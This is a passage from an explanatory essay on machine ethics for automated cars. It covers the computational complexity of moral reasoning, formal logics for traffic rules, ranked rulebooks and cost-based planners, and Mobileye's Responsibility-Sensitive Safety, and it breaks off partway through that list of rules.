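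Conflicts between duties add another kind of work, because the designers have to decide how bad each combination of broken duties would be. A plan might keep any of 4,096 subsets of twelve duties, or any of about 1.1 trillion subsets of forty. The car does not have to search through these subsets, because one check per duty is enough to find which duties a plan breaks. If the wrongs simply add up, the designers need only one weight per duty. But crossing the line and braking sharply might each be a small fault and together be dangerous when an ambulance is pulling out to pass. If any group of duties can interact like this, the designers may need a separate judgment for every subset.

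All of this assumes that the car has already identified the relevant duties and facts. Identifying them is part of the frame problem. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes introduced the name in 1969 for a difficulty in logic. A program that reasons about an action needs information about what the action leaves unchanged, and nobody can list all of it. Philosophers now often use the name for the broader question of how an agent can ignore irrelevant things without first examining them.

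Daniel Dennett illustrated the broader problem in 1984 with a robot that has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon that carries the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The designers then build a robot that works out the side effects of its actions. The bomb explodes while this robot is still proving that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. Their next robot sorts the effects into relevant and irrelevant ones, and the bomb explodes while it is still outside the room, working through thousands of irrelevant effects in order to ignore them.

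A car with forty duties could check whether each one applies, but no fixed list contains all the facts that could affect the answers. For example, the duty to yield to a pedestrian seems to apply until the car detects that the pedestrian is a police officer waving it through. The car would make mistakes if it never looked for such exceptions, but if it looked for every possible one it would run out of time to act, like Dennett's robots that were still reasoning when a bomb went off.

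### Whether simple rules avoid the problem

The evidence is mixed on whether a machine with fixed duties would avoid most of the work of predicting the future. Reynolds (2005), in *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, defined a test for acts under each of three ethical positions and analysed how long each test would take. The test for hedonism was the least complex. The tests for consequentialism and "deontologism", the position based on duties, fell into equivalent complexity classes, and both needed exponential time in the worst case.

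Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel reached a different result in 2020. They found that a computer can check a plan against some duty-based principles in linear time, so a plan twice as long takes about twice as much work. The utilitarian check was PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. They also found that checking principles about avoiding harm could be intractable. The disagreement with Reynolds probably comes from how each study formalised the theories. "Deontology" can mean tasks as different as looking up a prohibition and working out which rules everyone could accept.

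A stored rule of the form "in situation X, do Y" takes only one step to use. Stenseke points out that such a rule works only if the machine can recognise X and Y is right in every case of X. Somebody also has to supply the rules, and if 40 yes-or-no facts describe a situation, a complete table of rules needs about 1.1 trillion entries.

General moral rules need fewer entries, but they leave more for the machine to work out. Stenseke analyses several versions of the Golden Rule, which requires people to treat others as they themselves would like to be treated. An agent that consults only its own preferences compares n acts with p preferences, which takes n × p steps. This is quick but gives absurd results, since a judge who would hate prison could never send anyone there. Considering the preferences of the other people affected multiplies the number of steps by the number of people. With five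 manoeuvres, ten preferences each and six people, that is only 300 steps. The hard part is finding out what the preferences are, such as how much the cyclist minds having a car close behind.

A more subtle version of the Golden Rule requires people to apply it in the way they would want others to apply it. Stenseke doubts that anyone can usefully count the steps this takes, because the number depends on what the agents can understand and what they expect of each other. He draws part of the answer from game theory, where it is NP-hard to find a set of strategies that nobody would want to abandon alone and that also gives the greatest total benefit.

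Traffic lights avoid some of this difficulty. When one driver has a red light and another has a green one, neither gains by disobeying. Game theorists call such an arrangement a correlated equilibrium, and a computer can find one in polynomial time, although finding the best one is usually NP-hard. A car at a junction does not have to find an equilibrium, because the people who designed the traffic system have already done that.

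### Proving that a machine complies

Deontic logic, the formal logic of obligation and permission, can be used to check a machine's reasoning. Stenseke finds that logics which can express more tend to allow harder questions. A question that is easy to ask in English, such as whether every possible situation allows some act that violates no obligation, may take a computer an intractable amount of work to answer. Checking whether a statement holds in every situation is PSPACE-complete in several common logics of this general kind, and no general method can solve the problem for part of one logic about what agents bring about. Governatori and colleagues built a more manageable logic in 2013, but it allows only simple statements and their denials.

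Research on business regulation has produced similar results. Silvano Colombo Tosatto, Guido Governatori and Pierre Kelsen called their 2015 paper *Business Process Regulatory Compliance Is Hard*. A business process is a set of tasks that can branch, such as the steps a bank follows when someone applies for a loan. The process fully complies with an obligation if every possible way of carrying out the process complies. *Proving Regulatory Compliance* (2021) shows that checking full compliance can be coNP-complete even with a single unconditional obligation, if the language for writing the obligation is expressive enough.

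In a coNP problem, a "no" is quick to confirm once someone has the right evidence. Here, one run that breaks the rule shows that the process does not fully comply. To show that it does comply, an inspector may have to rule out a violation in every run, and ten two-way choices in a row make 1,024 runs. "Complete" means that the problem is among the hardest in its class, so a fast general method probably does not exist.

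But *Business Process Full Compliance with Respect to a Set of Conditional Obligation* (2020) gives a polynomial-time method for checking a whole set of conditional obligations. So a set of duties can be easier to check than a single duty, depending on what the drafters may write into each one. This is fairly encouraging for a car with many simple duties, but less helpful for duties full of exceptions. Traffic is also less orderly than a business process.

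### Learning what to do

A machine that has learned how to respond to a situation may not need to reason about it again. Stenseke connects this with virtue ethics, which emphasises moral character and the practical wisdom that people gain from experience. He asks how much experience a machine would need, and begins with the No Free Lunch theorem.

Suppose a program has to predict three days of weather, each sunny or rainy. There are eight possible sequences. Whatever method the program uses, it will be right every day in one sequence, wrong every day in another, and right half the time on average over all eight. To do better, it needs some assumption about which patterns are likely.

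The theory of probably approximately correct learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, shows how much such assumptions can help. Suppose that the learner has a set of candidate rules and that one of them is right. Let |H| be the number of candidates, ε the share of new cases the learner may get wrong, and δ the chance that it fails to do even that well. Then this many examples are enough:

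n = (1/ε) × ln(|H|/δ)

For situations described by 40 yes-or-no facts, with ε and δ both set at 1 percent, the formula gives about 76 trillion examples if every possible rule is a candidate. Assuming that the right rule is just a list of facts that must be true or false reduces the number to about 4,900. Finding the rule that fits the examples can still take a lot of computation.

Stenseke accepts that learning systems often do much better in practice than these theories suggest, and that researchers cannot fully explain why. He thinks the deeper moral difficulty is justifying the assumptions. If a car learned only from careful drivers on quiet streets, it might seem reasonable to build in the assumption that people at crossings always wait, but that assumption would be wrong on a busy street.

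### The machine that might never decide

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, argues that machines which learn their moral principles from data have a more basic limit. The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that this problem is undecidable, which means that no method gives the right answer in every case, however much time it has.

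Passamonti's example is a military drone that has learned three commitments: to destroy military targets (especially aircraft), to minimise collateral damage, and to respect international law. After the drone has decided to strike a base, civilians gather near the target. The drone must compute whether the strike is still consistent with its commitments, and it continues with its original plan in the meantime. If the computation never ends, the drone will strike without having made a new decision.

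Passamonti then imagines a "Moral Checking Machine" that could tell in advance whether the drone will reach a decision. Turing's result means no such checker can work in every case. Since Passamonti thinks a moral agent must be able to decide in all circumstances, he concludes that machines of this kind cannot be moral agents.

This conclusion is too strong. Turing ruled out a checker that works for all programs, but an engineer can still prove that a particular program always stops. Many programs run for a fixed number of steps, including ordinary neural networks that process an input once, layer by layer. A timer can stop the others. Passamonti could answer that a drone which carries on because its time has run out has not really decided anything. That is a good reason to worry about what the drone does by default, but its designers could make it abort the strike when time runs out.

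Passamonti also assumes, without argument, that a human operator would always reach a decision. He does mention that a moral agent must decide within the required time. For a car, this matters more than whether its program eventually finishes, because a program certain to finish in two minutes would still be too slow at a crossing.

### Combining rules with calculation

Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, on the widely held assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast solution. He thinks developers should aim for the best a machine can do with limited time, memory and knowledge, and that combining duties with consequentialist calculation is a promising approach. Such a hybrid can use rules to forbid some acts outright, to store the results of earlier calculations, or to provide a default when it has no other basis for a decision.

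In *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms* (2022), Stenseke and Balkenius tested a simple hybrid in a simulation with ten situations. Each situation offered several actions with random scores between −40 and +40, which the programs were not given at the start. One program tried every action and then searched for the best one each time. Another repeated an action that had already turned out well enough. The hybrid also tried every action, but then saved the best one as a rule for that situation.

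Each program made 300 decisions and began to settle after about 100. The program that accepted good enough actions was much faster than the full search, but its results were worse. The hybrid matched the best results of the full search with a twentieth of the computation.

The saving depends on meeting the same situations again, with the same actions and scores, and on being able to try bad actions safely. Stenseke and Balkenius say that full exploration makes sense only when no action has devastating consequences, so a car could not learn to yield to people by trial and error on real roads. It could learn in a simulator, but its rules would then be only as good as the simulator.

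Stenseke also cautions that a saved rule hides the earlier work, perhaps a long period of training, that makes it quick to use. He calls relying on such a rule "optimistic conservatism", the hope that whatever worked before is still right. The machine also has to determine when to set the rule aside and work out the answer afresh, which is the difficulty that Hare's two levels create for people.

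Stenseke extends these ideas to people in his moral tractability thesis, which holds that moral thinking and behaviour are limited to what an agent can feasibly compute. Psychologists could use the thesis to rule out theories of moral thought that would require impossible amounts of calculation. It also gives philosophers a standard: a moral theory meant to guide an agent should not set problems that are intractable with that agent's resources. Stenseke suggests it could also help people judge whether an agent acted wrongly or just lacked the time, memory or knowledge to do better.

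This standard for theories is close to Smith's Usability Demand, but puts more emphasis on computation. Stenseke applies it only to the extent that a theory aims to guide action, so a utilitarian could accept the standard and use a simpler decision procedure.

### Hard problems and ordinary streets

An NP-hardness result covers a whole class of problems of any size and usually concerns the worst cases. It does not show that a particular car will need two minutes to deal with one cyclist. Stenseke acknowledges that intractability is not a major concern if the problem is sure to stay small. Some large NP-hard problems are also manageable as long as one part of them stays small.

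A planner can avoid checking most of the 390,625 plans in the worked example. If a manoeuvre would hit the oncoming car in the first second, the planner can reject all 78,125 plans that begin with it. It can also combine plans that bring the car to the same place at the same time and speed. Suppose there are 200 combinations of place and speed at each second. Checking five manoeuvres from each of them against twelve duties, for 8 seconds, takes at most 96,000 checks. A computer can do this within a tenth of a second, and planning for 16 seconds would only double the number of checks. Considering the 27 combinations of other people's behaviour would multiply the work by 27, but a computer with many processors could divide the work among them.

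This shortcut works for duties that depend on where the car is now, such as keeping off the solid line. It works less well for the duty not to frighten the cyclist, which depends on how long the car has been close. The planner would have to keep separate records for a car that has just come close and one that has been there for 5 seconds. With nine possible durations, the work could be nine times as great, and each further duty of this kind could multiply it again. Whether the calculation becomes unmanageable therefore depends more on the kinds of duties than on how many there are.

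Stenseke says that a complexity analysis of a car's moral competence reveals little unless it starts from what that car can do. Stenseke and Balkenius allow that a well-trained car with specialised sensors might need very little computation to respond to a dilemma. In his doctoral thesis, *How to build nice robots* (2025), Stenseke recommends developing moral machines from the bottom up, with close attention to the human practices they will take part in. His impossibility argument does not count against this project, which is more modest than building a perfect moral agent.

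Many of his hardness results are also about finding the best option, and missing the best option is not always wrong. If the car finds a safe and lawful plan but overlooks a slightly more comfortable one, it has probably done nothing wrong. It can stop searching once it finds a plan that keeps every duty, because most traffic duties do not require the best option. For example, any plan that stays behind the solid line keeps the duty not to cross it. A consequentialist who always requires the best outcome cannot accept stopping there.

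Stenseke considers this reply and answers that if an act can be permissible without being the best, somebody has to justify where the limit lies. This is true, but people can do that before the car sets off, and traffic law already sets many of the limits. A harder problem for the reply is that finding even one plan that keeps every duty can be NP-hard when the duties interact in complicated ways. The search is usually easy when many such plans exist, and hardest when there are few or none.

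Sometimes no plan honours every duty. If an ambulance can get past only if the car crosses the solid line, the car cannot both make way and stay in its lane, however fast its computer is. It can look for plans that break the fewest duties. With twelve duties, there are only 299 ways to break three or fewer, including breaking none, so the number of combinations is not the main difficulty here. But if one plan breaks only the duty to make way and another only the duty not to cross the line, somebody has to decide which is worse, and more computing power will not settle that.

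## The view that every duty can be written down and ranked

Many engineers prefer to settle moral questions in advance, such as whether holding up an ambulance is worse than crossing a solid line. They write each duty as a formula or a score, rank the duties by importance, and program the car to look for the path that does best under the ranking. If this works, people can make the difficult moral choices in an office or a parliament, with plenty of time, and the car only has to do a calculation that it can finish in the tenth of a second before its next plan is due.

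### From a traffic rule to a formula

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about what is true at different times. Its symbol □ means "at every moment from now on". To write the rule that a driver must wait for the right of way, let g stand for "the car has the right of way" and p for "the car is driving through the junction". The rule is then:

□(¬g → ¬p)

The symbol ¬ means "not" and the arrow means "if … then", so the formula means that whenever the car does not have the right of way, it is not driving through the junction. *Algorithmic Ethics* uses this formula for one of the rules it examines. A computer can check a plan moment by moment and reject it if at any moment the car is driving through the junction (p is true) without the right of way (g is false). Another part of the software has to work out whether g is true.

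Exceptions make the formula longer. "Never cross a solid line" is □(s → ¬c), where s means the line beside the car is solid and c means the car is crossing it. If the law lets a driver cross the line to pass a cyclist travelling below 10 miles per hour, the rule becomes □((s ∧ ¬k) → ¬c), where ∧ means "and" and k means the car is passing such a cyclist. The extra symbol hardly slows the computer, but each exception adds another fact for the car to detect, and some exceptions have exceptions of their own.

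Defeasible logics handle this more neatly by storing each exception as a separate rule that overrides the general one. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) describes how Bhuiyan used such a logic for the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia. Bhuiyan simulated overtaking scenarios to test whether the system could identify when overtaking was safe, and asked experts to interpret the simulations. The system still needed a structured description of the car's surroundings to supply the facts.

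In *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law*, Prakken (2017) looks in Dutch traffic law for difficulties that include exceptions, conflicts between rules, changes in the rules, vagueness, and open texture, which means that nobody can settle in advance how a term applies to every new case. Vague and open-textured words are probably the hardest to turn into formulas. British law, for example, treats driving as careless if it falls below "what would be expected of a competent and careful driver". A programmer can write a symbol for "careful", but somebody still has to define it. The programmer could replace the word with a number, such as a two-second gap, which is exact but too short on ice. A system could instead be trained to estimate how careful a manoeuvre is, but then a proof that the car obeys the formula is only as reliable as the estimate.

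Even a precise rule can depend on a vague one. Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, point out that a car travelling at the speed limit in bad weather may still be driving without due care. They also discuss the British rule against driving on the pavement, which has an exception for saving life, putting out a fire or "meeting any other like emergency". There is very little case law on what counts as a like emergency.

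The Law Commission of England and Wales, which recommends legal reforms, asked the public whether automated cars should ever break these two rules, and 178 people and organisations responded. Reed and colleagues studied the published answers. Most respondents would let a car mount the kerb as a last resort to avoid a collision, a small majority would allow it at low speed to let an emergency vehicle pass, and about a third would allow it to keep traffic moving. A minority would never let a car mount the kerb. Some respondents would never let a car speed either, while others would allow it to finish overtaking before an oncoming vehicle arrived, perhaps for no more than 5 or 10 seconds.

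An exception with a time limit is easy to write as a formula, but the kerb exception is much harder because the car has to recognise an emergency. Reed and colleagues doubt that any list of rules or set of training examples could cover every case. They still want cars to be able to break traffic rules when that is safer, so a car needs some way to compare one breach with another.

### Rules as scores

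A formula that is only true or false is little help once the car has to break a rule, because it gives the same result for driving at 46 kilometres per hour in a 45 zone as for driving at 90. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) use scores instead, a method they developed for the self-driving cars of their company, nuTonomy. Each rule gives every possible outcome a number, which is zero for full compliance and higher for more serious breaches. For the speed limit, the score could be the number of seconds spent above 45 kilometres per hour, multiplied by how far the car's highest speed exceeded 45. Four seconds above the limit with a highest speed of 50 would score 20. For hitting people, they suggest the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid a collision still slows down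 as much as possible.

A rulebook is a set of these rules with an order of importance. The order may be partial, so the people who write it can leave some pairs of rules unranked. To compare path A with path B, the planner finds every rule on which A scores worse. A is at least as good as B if, for each of those rules, there is a more important rule on which A scores better.

Suppose a car is travelling at 9.5 metres per second (about 34 kilometres per hour) when it detects an obstacle 12 metres ahead. It can brake at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared, so it needs almost 13 metres to stop and will hit the obstacle if it stays in its lane. The opposite lane is empty, but the centre line is a double solid line. Censi and colleagues use a similar case without figures. The speed, distance and braking limit here come from another of their experiments, and the three seconds in the table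 are invented.

| Rule, most important first | Brake and stay in lane | Cross the centre line |
|---|---|---|
| Do not collide (speed at impact) | 2.5 metres per second | 0 |
| Do not cross the double line (time across it) | 0 | 3 seconds |

Crossing scores worse than staying does on the line rule but better on the collision rule. The collision rule is more important, and staying does not score better on any rule ranked above it, so crossing is the better option and the planner crosses the line. It would also cross if it had to spend 10 seconds on the wrong side, provided the lane stayed empty.

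When the rules form a single ranking from most to least important, the planner compares paths on the most important rule first and moves to the next only if they tie, as in alphabetical order. Finding the path that ranks first is a form of minimum-violation planning, which researchers had been developing since about 2013. nuTonomy's planner found this path by searching a network of possible movements. Since it could always pick the least bad path, it never had to report that no acceptable path existed.

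The order of the rules also matters in slow traffic. In one experiment by Censi and colleagues, a car had to pass a stationary vehicle. When they ranked lane keeping above side clearance, the planned path stayed inside the lane and passed close to the vehicle. Reversing the order made the path cross the lane boundary to leave more room. Passing a cyclist involves much the same choice, except that the clearance protects a person.

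### Turning the ranking into one number

In 2019 nuTonomy's software used about 15 rules to drive in a limited area. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules of the road in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in about a dozen groups ranked by importance. The 200 would include rare duties such as not scaring farm animals.

If a planner records only whether a path follows or breaks each rule, N rules allow 2ᴺ patterns of followed and broken rules, which is 32,768 for 15 rules and about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ for 200. A planner that looked for a path matching the best pattern, then the second best, and so on might have to solve a separate planning problem for every pattern.

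In *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, Veer and colleagues avoid this by giving a path points for each rule it keeps. Each rule is worth more points than all the less important rules combined. The least important rule is worth *a* points, the next *a*², and the most important of *N* rules *a*ᴺ, where *a* is slightly greater than 2. The table applies their value of *a*, 2.01, to three of their rules.

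| Rank | No collision (8.12) | Solid line (4.04) | Minimum speed (2.01) | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kept | Kept | Kept | 14.17 |
| 2 | Kept | Kept | Broken | 12.16 |
| 3 | Kept | Broken | Kept | 10.13 |
| 4 | Kept | Broken | Broken | 8.12 |
| 5 | Broken | Kept | Kept | 6.05 |
| 6 | Broken | Kept | Broken | 4.04 |
| 7 | Broken | Broken | Kept | 2.01 |
| 8 | Broken | Broken | Broken | 0 |

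The planner does not need this table when it runs. It adds up the points for each path it considers and looks for the highest total. The full score is:

R = Σ [aᴺ⁻ⁱ⁺¹ × step(ρᵢ) + ρᵢ/N]

Here i is the rule's place in the ranking, starting from 1 for the most important, and ρᵢ is the margin by which the path keeps the rule. For the solid line, the margin could be the smallest distance between the car and the line during the plan, negative if the car crosses it. The step function is 1 if the margin is zero or more and 0 if it is negative. The last term adds the average margin so the planner can choose between two paths that keep the same rules. Veer and colleagues limit the size of the margins and prove that the average can never make a path rank above one with a better pattern.

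An optimiser improves a path by making small changes in the direction that raises the score. It cannot do this with a step function, which is flat except for one sudden jump, so Veer and colleagues replace each step with a steep S-shaped curve. The proof does not quite hold for the curve. With the steepness they use in an illustration, a path that avoids a collision by a margin of 0.01 earns only 57 percent of the 8.12 points for doing so, or about 4.7. A path that collides but comfortably keeps the other two rules earns about 6. A steeper curve or a safety margin around other vehicles would reduce this problem, and in their tests they did put a large rectangle around each vehicle.

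The planner first builds a tree of rough paths from six manoeuvres, which combine braking or accelerating with steering left, right or straight ahead. Five manoeuvres in a row make 7,776 paths. A graphics processor builds the tree and finds the best of them in less than 0.04 seconds. An optimiser then improves that path in up to ten steps, the car carries out the first action, and the planner starts again. The planner may miss the best path, because the optimiser can stop at a path that is only better than similar ones.

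Veer and colleagues tested the planner in simulation with six rules on a straight road and seven at a junction. On the straight road it took an average of 0.091 to 0.094 seconds per plan and never more than 0.097. At the junction it averaged about 0.105 seconds, with a maximum of 0.133, which is slightly too slow for a planning cycle of a tenth of a second. These results are from 2022, on a powerful desktop computer, and newer hardware would probably be faster.

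These times address the worry about 2ᴺ patterns fairly well, because the planner solves two optimisation problems however many rules there are. They are less relevant to Stenseke's larger worry, because Veer and colleagues gave the planner the other vehicles' future movements and left prediction to other software. The planner therefore never had to account for several things a pedestrian might do.

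Six or seven rules are too few to show that the method would work with 200. If all 200 had separate ranks, the most important would be worth about 4 × 10⁶⁰ points and the least important about 2. Computers usually store such numbers to no more than about 16 digits, so rounding would erase the points for most of the lower-ranked rules. Censi and colleagues suggest grouping the rules. With a dozen ranks, the top one would be worth only about 4,300 points, so rounding would no longer be a problem, but somebody would have to decide how to compare breaches within a group.

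### Costs for breaking a rule

An older method allows comparisons across all the rules. In *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, a chapter of the book *Autonomes Fahren*, Gerdes and Thornton (2015) start by treating duties as constraints, or limits on the car's movement. Mathematically, a dilemma is a situation in which no combination of steering, braking and acceleration satisfies every constraint. Each constraint that engineers add makes a dilemma more likely.

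One proposed remedy for conflicts between duties is the soft constraint, which the car satisfies whenever it can. When it cannot, the software replaces the constraint with a very large penalty for breaking it. Engineers can rank the duties by giving the more important ones larger penalties. The car follows its duties as fixed rules until they conflict, and then it compares the penalties for breaking them, as a consequentialist would.

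Gerdes and Thornton suggest treating collision avoidance as a rule and traffic laws as costs. People already apply traffic laws flexibly, and a driver who keeps exactly to the limit in the fast lane of a motorway will soon annoy others. Google had programmed its self-driving cars to exceed the limit if the operator told them to. But an engineer has to set each cost as a particular number, and in doing so decides how much that traffic law matters. If the cost of speeding is low, the car will speed whenever it is late enough.

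### Working out what a car ought to do

Temporal logic can describe what a car does, but it is poorly suited to describing what the car ought to do. A car that always stays in its lane must be in its lane now, but a car that *ought* to stay in its lane may have left it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, explain that this difference matters most after a breach. If an engineer writes the duty as "the car is always in its lane" and the car then leaves its lane, the two statements contradict each other. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the formula cannot be used to work out what the car should do next.

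Dominance Act Utilitarianism, a logic developed by the philosopher John Horty, can be used to derive an automated car's duties from a tree of possible futures. Each action rules out some of these futures, and the designer gives every future a value. One action dominates another if it leads to better futures whatever the other road users do. The car ought to bring about a result if every undominated action guarantees it.

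For example, a car can stay behind a slower one or overtake it in the opposite lane and risk a head-on collision. If every future in which it stays behind is better than every future in which it pulls out, it ought to stay behind. If it pulls out anyway, the best futures are now the ones in which it gets back into its lane, so it ought to do that. The designer does not have to write a separate rule for a car that has already failed to do what it ought to.

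*Algorithmic Ethics*, their longer 2021 paper, gives a program that does this automatically. The program takes a simplified model of a car's control software and finds the best and worst futures each action could lead to. It discards an action if its best future is worse than the worst future of some other action, then checks whether all the remaining actions guarantee the result in question. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the size of the model but exponentially with the length of the formula for the duty. Engineers can run the program while designing the car, so the tenth-of-a-second limit does not apply.

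Shea-Blymyer and Abbas used a program to analyse a published controller that lets a car join and leave a motorway. The analysis showed that the car had no duty to avoid collisions altogether, because none of its actions could guarantee that a reckless driver would not hit it. Avoiding collisions was a duty that the drivers could fulfil only together. In a revised model, the other driver could collide with the car only if the car refused to yield. When yielding had a high enough value, the car had a duty not to collide in the next step. When the researchers changed the values so that refusing to yield was also among the best actions, the duty disappeared and the car was permitted to drive aggressively.

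They also applied the logic to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules that Intel's Mobileye division published for avoiding collisions. Two of the six rules were too vague to translate into it. One requires a car to be careful where visibility is limited, and the other requires it to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. The rule that a driver must not take the right of way was incomplete, because traffic would stop if nobody ever gave it. The researchers added a collective duty on the drivers to give it to someone.

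Their first formula for this rule required a car either to stay out of the junction or to have permission from every other car. A car that slides into the junction on a wet road can no longer stay out, so under the formula it had a duty to make every other car give way. The researchers replaced the formula with □(¬g → ¬p), but this seems to have the same fault. It is equivalent to requiring the car either to have the right of way or to stay out, so a sliding car still has a duty to make sure it has the right of way.

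The most serious problem they found concerns accidents between other people. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety makes a car responsible only for avoiding accidents that it is involved in. A car that brakes repeatedly may cause the driver behind to brake too, and a third driver may then hit the second. The rules do not require the first car to refrain from causing this. In the logic, choosing not to refrain from something is the same as doing it, so the rules allow a car to cause a crash between two others.

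This is a real gap, although the proof covers less than the example suggests. In this logic, a car brings about an accident only if its action guarantees the accident. Repeated braking usually only makes an accident more likely, so a rule against bringing about accidents would not prohibit it.

### Missing rules

A program can find a contradiction between two rules or derive an absurd conclusion from one, but it cannot detect that a rule about ambulances is missing. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas found the gap about other people's accidents because they already thought, from everyday driving, that a driver can be at fault for such an accident. The seven rules that Veer and colleagues used at the junction do not mention cyclists, pedestrians waiting to cross or the comfort of passengers.

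Engineers can reply that they will add rules as they discover them. Censi and colleagues prove that adding a rule at the bottom of a rulebook does not change any earlier preference between two paths. This would let a country fix the main rules and a manufacturer add its own below them. But a missing duty to make way for ambulances belongs near the top, and a rule added there can reverse earlier preferences. Veer and colleagues inserted a stop-sign rule in the middle of their ranking, above the minimum-speed rule it conflicts with, without having to adjust any other settings. That is encouraging, but a person can check their seven rules by eye. A new rule in a rulebook of 200 could conflict with any of the others.

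Human drivers have no complete list of their duties and rely on judgment when the rules don't cover a situation. Reed and colleagues want automated cars to have something similar, which they call an ethical goal function, a mathematical statement of how much different results matter, such as harm to each kind of road user. The car would use this function when traffic rules are insufficient. It would help in unforeseen cases, as long as it includes whatever is at stake in them.

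### Who decides the order

An experiment by Censi and colleagues shows how much can depend on the ranking. Two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and both move slowly towards the car, which cannot avoid hitting one of them. When a single rule covered all collisions, the planner steered the car into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to brake and so reduced the speed of the crash. The researchers then split the rule in two and ranked avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding those that would be someone else's. The planner now kept the car in its lane, which led to a faster crash for which the other driver would be to blame.

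A company has a financial reason to prefer the second ranking, and the people in the vehicles have reason to prefer the first. Censi and colleagues think that engineers should not make this choice. They put human safety at the top but leave the order of everything else open to discussion, and they want national or global regulations to set the important priorities after a public debate. Reed and colleagues likewise want legislators to define the goal function, with advice from the public. The developers they spoke to wanted clear guidance rather than having to decide themselves. Reed and colleagues reject the proposal of an "ethical knob" that would let passengers choose how far the car favours them over other people, partly because a selfish setting could kill a pedestrian.

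A public debate may not produce agreement. The Law Commission's respondents disagreed about kerbs and speeding, and the specialists whom Suryana and colleagues interviewed in 2025 disagreed about a single cyclist on an otherwise empty road. But a rulebook does not require full agreement, since it can leave some pairs of rules unranked and let manufacturers choose. Legislatures also pass traffic laws without unanimous support. Any car that has to choose which of two rules to break will follow some order of priority, and people outside the company can at least criticise that order if it is written down.

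### When a small breach outweighs a large one

A strict ranking can require the wrong choice even if everyone accepts it. Suppose the rule against crossing a solid line ranks above the duty to make way for an ambulance. The car then may not put its tyres 5 centimetres over the line for two seconds to let an ambulance through, even if the ambulance would otherwise have to wait a minute. With the opposite ranking, the car would drive entirely on the wrong side of the line to save the ambulance half a second, as long as it hit nobody. Neither ranking is right in both cases, because the better choice depends on how serious each breach is.

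Scores alone do not solve this. They measure how serious a breach is, but any difference on the more important rule still decides the choice. Engineers can make the scores more forgiving, for example by counting a crossing of less than 10 centimetres as zero. They can also split a rule, so that driving on the wrong side ranks above delaying an ambulance and touching the line ranks below it. Rulebooks also let engineers give two rules the same rank and add their weighted scores. Censi and colleagues did this for a car that had to change lanes near a junction. They combined a penalty for changing lanes too close to the junction with a penalty for turning sharply, and the planned path depended on the weight they gave to the turn.

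Soft constraints give every rule a weight, so a large enough breach of a minor duty can outweigh a small breach of a major one. But engineers then have to choose all the weights, which a ranking was supposed to make unnecessary. A mixture seems most reasonable, with weights inside each group of similar duties and a strict order between the groups. People would have far fewer comparisons to argue about with a dozen groups than with 200 separate weights.

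A strict order is most attractive for the highest-ranked duties, since hardly anyone would trade a person's life for a smoother ride. But a real planner works with probabilities. Almost every path carries some small risk of hitting someone, and two paths almost never carry exactly the same risk. A planner that considers the second rule only when two paths tie on the first will hardly ever reach the second, and it will delay everyone behind it for reductions in risk too small to measure. Veer and colleagues left uncertain predictions for later work. The obvious remedy is to treat risks below some threshold as zero, but someone would have to decide how much risk to a pedestrian the planner may ignore.

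## The view that an automated driver should owe only a few duties

Ranking a car's 200 rules determines which ones it should break first, but it doesn't shorten the list. Some engineers and lawyers would rather cut the list. They think an automated driver owes other people reasonable care and not much more, so it doesn't have to work out how to do the most good on the road. Their argument draws on an old distinction between harming people and failing to help them.

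### Duties not to harm and duties to help

A negative duty is a duty not to do something, such as hit a pedestrian, and a positive duty is a duty to do something, such as stop for an injured cyclist. The philosopher Philippa Foot argued in 1967 that negative duties are stricter. Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair discuss two of her examples in a book about self-driving cars, which Hölzer (2025) reviews in *Enter Technico*. In one, a judge could prevent a riot by having an innocent person executed. Foot thought the judge must refuse, because the duty not to kill outweighs the duty to save the people the rioters would harm. In the other, the trolley case, the trolley's driver will kill somebody whichever way he steers. Only negative duties are in conflict there, so Foot thought the driver may choose the lesser harm.

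Negative duties are also easier to keep all at once, because a stationary car cannot speed, cross a line or squeeze past a cyclist. In the street scene, a car that slows gently to a halt behind the cyclist keeps the first seven duties in the table, and probably stops frightening the cyclist as well. It finds this plan without comparing thousands of others. It mostly fails positive duties, since it holds up the traffic behind, does not take its passenger any further and may block the ambulance. Stopping can also be dangerous, because on a fast road another driver may run into the car.

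Each opportunity to do good adds another positive duty. On one trip a car might pass a broken-down van, a mattress lying in the road and a cyclist with a puncture. If it had a duty to help whenever it could, it would have to decide which of them to stop for, and stopping for one might mean reaching the next too late. With ten such opportunities, there are 1,024 possible choices of which to stop for. Singer's donor has the same problem with money, but has more time to decide than a car moving at 50 kilometres per hour.

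A car can fulfill some positive duties with almost no effect on its driving. It can report the mattress a few seconds later, while it drives on, so the report takes no time from the planning cycle. But stopping to help changes where the car goes, so it can conflict with everything else the car has to do.

### Never causing a crash

The best-known short list for automated cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, Mobileye's set of rules. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) ask only that the car never cause a crash, and that it drive carefully enough to allow for other people's reasonable mistakes. They offer this as an interpretation of the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm others. They reject a stricter duty never to be in a crash, because no car could keep it. A car in the middle lane of a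 busy motorway cannot guarantee that none of the cars around it will hit it, and it could avoid such positions only by staying parked.

They build the model from five rules of common sense:

1. Do not run into anyone from behind.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Wait for others to give you the right of way, and do not take it.
4. Take care where you cannot see far.
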